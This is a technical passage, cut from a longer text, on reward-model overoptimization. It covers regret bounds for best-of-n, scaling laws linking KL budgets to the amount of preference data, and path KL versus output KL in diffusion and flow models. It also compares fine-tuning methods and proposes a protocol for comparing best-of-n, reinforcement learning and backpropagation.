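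Neither method corrects the proxy's errors. Aminian and colleagues study regret, the true reward lost compared with always giving the best possible answer. For best-of-n with a very large n, their upper bound on regret is

largest error × ( √C_proxy + √C_true )

The largest error is the biggest gap between proxy and true reward for any answer. C_proxy is 1 divided by the reference model's probability of giving an answer with the highest proxy reward, and C_true is the same for true reward. If both probabilities are 1 in 10,000, the square roots of C_proxy and C_true are both 100. If rewards are between 0 and 1, a largest error of 0.005 then raises the bound to 1, which is uninformative because two rewards can't differ by more than 1 anyway.

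The bound for soft best-of-n replaces the largest error with an average that gives extra weight to large errors, then adds log(C_true)/β because soft selection pursues the reward less strongly. A moderate β can therefore give a better guarantee when the proxy has a few very large errors. A better guarantee doesn't prove lower regret, but in an experiment with a 1-billion-parameter language model and a weak reward model, soft selection reduced the drop in answer quality at large n, as judged by a language model.

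Expected true reward can have more than one turning point under best-of-n, although Khalaf and colleagues state that it has at most one under best-of-n and Best-of-Poisson, whatever the true reward is. Suppose answers are good (true reward 1) between the 50th and 90th percentiles of proxy reward and above the 99.9th, and bad (true reward 0) everywhere else. The average true reward under best-of-n rises to 0.61 at n = 3, falls to about 0.05 near n = 45, and then climbs toward 1. The claim holds for best-of-n if true reward itself rises and then falls as proxy reward increases. A first drop in held-out reward is therefore not conclusive, and an experiment should continue well beyond it.

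### How much divergence the training data can support

*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, by Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, connects the divergence budget to the number of comparisons used to train the proxy. In their theory, every possible answer has an independent, normally distributed gold reward and suits a given prompt with probability p. A dataset of M comparisons covers at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM suit the prompt. The optimizer knows nothing about the other answers, so it can do no better than choose the best of these. The average gain from doing so is at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)). Together with the limit from the budget, this gives

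gain ≤ σ√( 2 min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

They also show how to come close to this limit by comparing every pair among √(2M) answers in the dataset. The gain then approaches or exceeds σ√(2 min{K, log(p√(2M))}) as the budget and the dataset grow. Gold reward therefore grows roughly as the square root of K or of log M, whichever is smaller. Random errors in the labels don't change this form.

Aouad and colleagues conclude that K should be close to log(pM). With 300,000 comparisons and p = 1, the two formulas imply that extra divergence stops helping between 6.7 and 13.3 nats. With p = 0.01, the range is 2.0 to 8.7 nats. Nobody can measure p for a real language model, so the rule is more useful for adjusting a budget than for setting one. Doubling the comparisons justifies at most about 0.7 extra nats. Doubling n adds the same amount to the KL of best-of-n, so a developer with twice as much data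 could at most double n.

In this theory, exceeding the divergence budget is wasteful but not harmful, because gold reward levels off and never falls. The proxy used in the proofs is the best possible estimate of gold reward given the comparisons, so its expected value is correct however strongly it is optimized. A real proxy makes systematic errors on unfamiliar answers, which can cause gold reward to start falling before or after log(pM).

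Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model to compare answers from a 4-billion-parameter language model. They trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons. They ran best-of-n with up to 8,192 answers (about 8 nats) on each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest gold reward for each proxy.

For the smallest proxy, formulas based on √(log M) and log M explained 99.2% and 99.0% of the variation in peak gold reward, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. When a third of the labels were wrong, log M fitted slightly better than √(log M) for this proxy. The case for √(log M) is stronger with the two larger proxies, for which statistical tests favored it over log M when the labels were accurate.

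Policy tilting, the other optimizer in the experiments, gave nearly the same fits. Aouad and colleagues reweighted the same 8,192 answers in proportion to exp(β × proxy reward), without training a policy. Tilting can't produce an answer that the reference model didn't generate, so the agreement doesn't show that PPO or backpropagation would follow the same law. The fits also describe the height of the peak, not the KL at which it occurs, so the advice on setting K comes mainly from the theory.

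### What path KL measures

The budgets above are in output KL, which compares the distributions of finished outputs. For diffusion models, researchers usually report path KL:

path KL = Σ_t E[ ‖μ_θ − μ_ref‖² / 2σ_t² ]

where the average is over the fine-tuned model's own paths. Each term is the KL between two normal distributions with the same variance but different means. The terms add up because each step depends only on the current image, as *Stochastic Control for Fine-tuning Diffusion Models* (2024) explains. Fan, Watkins and colleagues (2023), in *DPOK*, use this sum as a penalty in policy-gradient training and prove that output KL can't exceed it. We can see why by splitting the path KL in two:

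path KL = output KL + average KL between the two models' paths to the same finished image

The last term can't be negative. *Improving Discrete Diffusion Unmasking Policies Beyond Explicit Reference Policies* (2025) proves the same inequality for models that generate text by filling in blanks.

For best-of-n, path KL equals output KL. Best-of-n chooses among complete paths by looking only at the finished images, so it doesn't change the relative likelihood of the paths that lead to any given image, and the extra term is zero.

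For a fine-tuned model, the extra term can be large. In a two-step chain where each step adds noise of variance 1, suppose fine-tuning shifts the first step up by 3 and the second down by 3. The output distribution does not change, so output KL is zero, but path KL is 9/2 + 9/2 = 9 nats.

Path KL also depends on how a change is spread across steps. Shifting the output of this chain by 2 units gives an output KL of 1 nat. If each step contributes half the shift, path KL is also 1 nat, but if one step makes the whole shift, path KL is 2 nats. In a chain of 50 equally noisy steps, making the whole shift in one step would produce 50 times as much path KL as output KL. For the same output shift, path KL is therefore higher for methods that concentrate their changes in a few steps, particularly steps with little noise.

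### Why equal reported budgets can mean unequal movement

If the sampler adds no noise after the start (σ_t = 0), as in most backpropagation experiments, any difference between the means makes the path KL infinite, though the output KL can still be tiny. For example, if a one-dimensional generator outputs its starting noise and fine-tuning adds 0.1 to every output, the output KL is only 0.005 nats.

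Flow models, which are closely related to diffusion models, predict a velocity, the direction and speed at which the noisy image should change. The standard sampler follows this velocity deterministically. Policy gradients need a noisy sampler, so Flow-GRPO, described in *CrystalGRPO* (2026), adds noise and corrects the velocity to compensate. *VGGRPO* (2026) explains that samplers with different amounts of noise then produce the same distribution of images, provided the velocity is exact.

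They don't give the same path KL. By the formula in *RAPP3R* (2026), the KL of a step of length Δt is

(Δt/2) ( 1/σ_t + σ_t(1−t)/2t )² ‖v_θ − v_ref‖²

where v is the velocity and t runs from 1 for pure noise to 0 for the finished image. Flow-GRPO sets σ_t = a√(t/(1−t)), which makes the KL of every step proportional to (1/a + a/2)². At a = 1 this factor is 2.25, and at a = 0.1 it is 101. Two teams that made the same change to the same network could therefore report path KLs that differ by a factor of 45, only because one used less noise.

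Researchers also use "KL" for quantities that don't measure the whole distance from the reference model in nats:

- According to *DLPO* (2024), the code for DPOK uses a plain distance between the two models' noise predictions, without dividing by the noise variance.
- *Flow-DPPO* (2026) measures divergence from the previous version of the model, to limit the size of each update. A hundred updates that each shift a normal distribution by a tenth of a standard deviation cost 0.005 nats apiece, or 0.5 in total. If they all go the same way, the final model is 50 nats from the original.
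- *JKO-GRPO* (2026), which trains robot-control models, adds noise at only one randomly chosen denoising step, so the formula applies to that step alone.

Suppose all three optimizers had a path KL budget of 6 nats. Best-of-1,000 would use all of it to change the outputs, reinforcement learning might use much of it to change intermediate sampling steps, and backpropagation with a deterministic sampler would exceed it at the first update. Reinforcement learning would also appear to overoptimize later if we plotted held-out reward against path KL rather than output KL.

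### What equal output KL can hide

Even exact output KL doesn't show what kind of change an optimizer made. We can split it by proxy reward, much as we split path KL by finished image:

output KL = KL between the distributions of proxy reward + average KL among outputs with equal proxy reward

Best-of-n doesn't change the relative probabilities of outputs with the same proxy reward, so none of its KL comes from such changes. PPO can make them. If rewards start out normally distributed and PPO raises the mean proxy reward by 3 standard deviations at 50 nats of KL, the gain itself required only 4.5 nats. The other 45.5 came from changing the shape of the reward distribution or the relative probabilities of outputs with the same proxy reward. This is one way to understand Gao, Schulman and Hilton's finding that the two optimizers use KL very differently.

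Training can also do serious damage with a small increase in KL. If one answer in a million is dangerous and training raises this to one in 100, KL increases by only 0.08 nats, less than half the increase from taking the better of two samples.

*Reward-Directed Score-Based Diffusion Models via q-Learning* (Gao, Zha and Zhou, 2025) studies a problem small enough to estimate output KL from samples. The data are points arranged in a spiral in a plane. The reward is 1 for a point inside a vertical strip and 0 outside it, so a generator's average reward is the share of its points that land in the strip. The paper compares three reinforcement learning methods. DDPO has no penalty, DPOK penalizes path KL from a pretrained model, and the paper's own q-learning method penalizes departures from the data, whose score it estimates directly from the data points.

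In both tables, KL measures how far the generated points are from the data, in nats. The first table shows the results with a good pretrained model.

| Method | Average reward | KL from the data |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 0.52 | 0.17 |
| DPOK | 0.80 | 0.38 |
| q-learning | 0.80 | 0.39 |
| DPOK | 0.90 | 0.69 |
| q-learning | 0.90 | 0.66 |
| DDPO | 1.00 | 2.97 |

DDPO moved every point into the strip but diverged much more than it needed to. If about 52% of the data lie in the strip, a generator could get a perfect reward by sampling only from those data, with a divergence of log(1/0.52), or 0.65 nats. Most of DDPO's 2.97 nats therefore came from distorting the pattern inside the strip, which the reward doesn't measure. We can't compare DDPO with the others at equal reward, because Gao, Zha and Zhou report it only at a reward of 1.00.

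They repeated the test with a pretrained model that had received less training.

| Method | Average reward | KL from the data |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 0.55 | 0.68 |
| DPOK | 0.80 | 1.03 |
| q-learning | 0.80 | 0.42 |
| DPOK | 0.90 | 1.21 |
| q-learning | 0.90 | 0.64 |

DPOK ended much further from the data than q-learning did at the same reward. It stayed close to its reference model, but that model was poor. A small divergence from the reference model therefore indicates good outputs only if the reference model is good.

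The study includes no pathwise method because the reward's gradient is zero everywhere except at the edges of the strip, where it is undefined. If the strip had smooth edges, researchers could add backpropagation and compare all the methods with little compute.

### Other ways to match optimizers

Comparing optimizers at equal proxy reward requires no probabilities and works with any sampler, but it doesn't show which method can reach the higher peak. Clark and colleagues also found that a single optimizer can produce different held-out rewards at the same proxy reward.

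Researchers can compare whole frontiers by running each method at several penalty strengths and keeping the best held-out reward at each level of proxy reward, much as Kang and colleagues did in their tests of SQDF. This takes many runs, and a method with more runs will tend to look better, because the best of many noisy results is partly luck. Researchers can remove this bias by choosing the best settings on one set of prompts and reporting results on another.

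An experiment in *Diffusion Alignment Beyond KL* (Ou, Si and colleagues, 2026) shows that comparing optimizers at single points can leave their ranking unclear. They trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPSv2 with GRPO, a policy-gradient method, and with two versions of their own method, VMPO. CLIPScore measures how well an image matches its caption.

| Method | HPSv2 (proxy) | ImageReward | CLIPScore | Diversity (DreamSim) |
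|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.237 | 0.03 | 0.272 | 0.44 |
| GRPO | 0.268 | 0.34 | 0.265 | 0.32 |
| VMPO-R2G | 0.272 | 0.34 | 0.271 | 0.37 |
| VMPO-Diff | 0.282 | 0.50 | 0.262 | 0.29 |

VMPO-R2G matched or beat GRPO on every measure, so we can rank those two, although some of the differences are within the reported uncertainty. VMPO-Diff had the highest proxy reward and ImageReward but the lowest CLIPScore and diversity. An earlier VMPO-Diff checkpoint with the same proxy reward as VMPO-R2G might have done better or worse than VMPO-R2G on the other measures.

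VMPO also changes the training objective without changing the target. It minimizes the variance of log( π_ref e^{r/β} / π ), which is zero only when π is the tilted distribution. Ou and colleagues prove that the gradient of this variance equals that of the usual KL objective when the samples are freshly drawn from the current model.

**Chi-squared divergence**, χ² = E_ref[(π/π_ref)²] − 1, gives more weight than KL to outputs that have become far more likely. The proxy's average error on the optimized outputs is at most √(1 + χ²) times its root-mean-square error on the reference model's outputs.

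For best-of-n, χ² is at most (n−1)²/(2n−1), or about 499 at n = 1,000. The tilted distribution with the same average reward has a χ² of about 36,600, because it makes a few outputs tens of thousands of times more likely, whereas best-of-1,000 makes none more than 1,000 times as likely. Best-of-1,000 is therefore closer to the reference model by χ², although it is further away by KL. If the proxy's root-mean-square error is 0.1 standard deviations, the average error under best-of-1,000 is at most 2.2, so at least 1.0 of the 3.24 gained is real. For the tilted distribution, the bound on the average error is 19, which is larger than the gain and so doesn't guarantee that any of it is real.

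Aminian and colleagues credit Huang and colleagues with a remedy for overoptimization that penalizes chi-squared divergence. But chi-squared divergence between image generators is even harder to estimate than KL, because a few very large density ratios can determine the result.

**Wasserstein distance** measures how far, on average, the reference model's outputs must move to become the optimized ones. It stays finite for deterministic samplers. Researchers can easily find an upper bound by generating an image with each model from the same starting noise and averaging the distance between the two images. But the result depends on how they define distance. Pixel distance exaggerates harmless shifts, while distance between a neural network's features may miss the same flaws that the reward model misses. *JKO-GRPO* adds a Wasserstein term to training, but this only limits how far the model moves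 and doesn't settle how to compare it with best-of-n.

Developers care how much compute an optimizer uses, but the ranking by compute depends on the hardware and on how often they use the model. Best-of-20 generates 19 extra images per use, so after 4,000 uses it has generated as many extra images as a fine-tuning run that generates 76,000, ignoring the compute for the updates. Comparing compute helps in choosing a method but reveals little about how each one exploits a reward model.

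### A protocol for a fair three-way test

An image generator is the natural choice for the test, because all three optimizers work on it without approximating the choice of tokens.

1. **Build the rewards.** Use a large image scorer as the gold reward. Have it compare 100,000 pairs of images from the reference model, and train five differentiable proxies on 20,000 pairs each. Build the proxies on a different pretrained network from the gold scorer's, so that they don't share its features.
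2. **Match the generators.** Use the same starting weights, captions, trainable parameters and noisy sampler for every method. Run backpropagation through the full chain if it is stable. Add separate runs with a deterministic sampler and a truncated gradient, since that is how people usually use it.
3. **Tune equally.** Allow each fine-tuning method the same number of trial runs, and choose its settings by gold reward on captions that play no further part.
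4. **Vary the restraint.** Train against each proxy with no penalty and with three strengths of path KL penalty, which makes 20 runs per method. Use the noisy sampler for all penalized runs.
5. **Extend best-of-n.** Generate 10,000 images for each of 100 test captions. If scores are normally distributed, this reaches about 3.9 standard deviations.
6. **Save by score.** Save a model each time proxy reward rises by 0.25 standard deviations of the reference model's scores for the same caption. A schedule based on updates could skip the peak of a fast method. Continue for at least one standard deviation past the first peak in gold reward.
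7. **Measure more than gold reward.** For each saved model, record an unrelated scorer's rating, diversity for each caption, updates, reward evaluations and GPU time. Collect human ratings at a few equal levels of proxy reward.
8. **Bracket the output KL.** Path KL under the noisy sampler gives an upper limit. The inequality at the start of this section gives a lower limit for any function f, including one learned by a classifier that tries to tell the two models' images apart. With 10,000 images, such an estimate can't reliably confirm more than about 9 nats.

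At the GPU times Lee and colleagues reported, 20 runs would take about 34 GPU-hours with DRaFT (backpropagation) and 1,440 with DDPO (reinforcement learning). Continuing the runs past the peak would take somewhat more. Generating the million images for best-of-n would take about 280 GPU-hours at one image per second.

The main result should be the difference in gold reward between each pair of methods at equal proxy reward, calculated separately for each proxy and then averaged. If this difference varies between proxies with a standard deviation of 0.1, five proxies would give a 95% confidence interval of about ±0.12, and ten would narrow it to ±0.07. The next results should be the height of each peak and the proxy reward at which it occurs. If best-of-n shows no peak, this should be reported as "no peak up to 3.9 standard deviations", since it could still peak later.

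The extra backpropagation runs help identify the cause of any difference. If backpropagation loses more gold reward than reinforcement learning only with the deterministic sampler and truncated gradient, those implementation choices are responsible. If it also loses more with the full gradient and the same noisy sampler, researchers should repeat the reinforcement-learning runs with larger batches and smaller updates. Theory predicts that the two curves will then converge.
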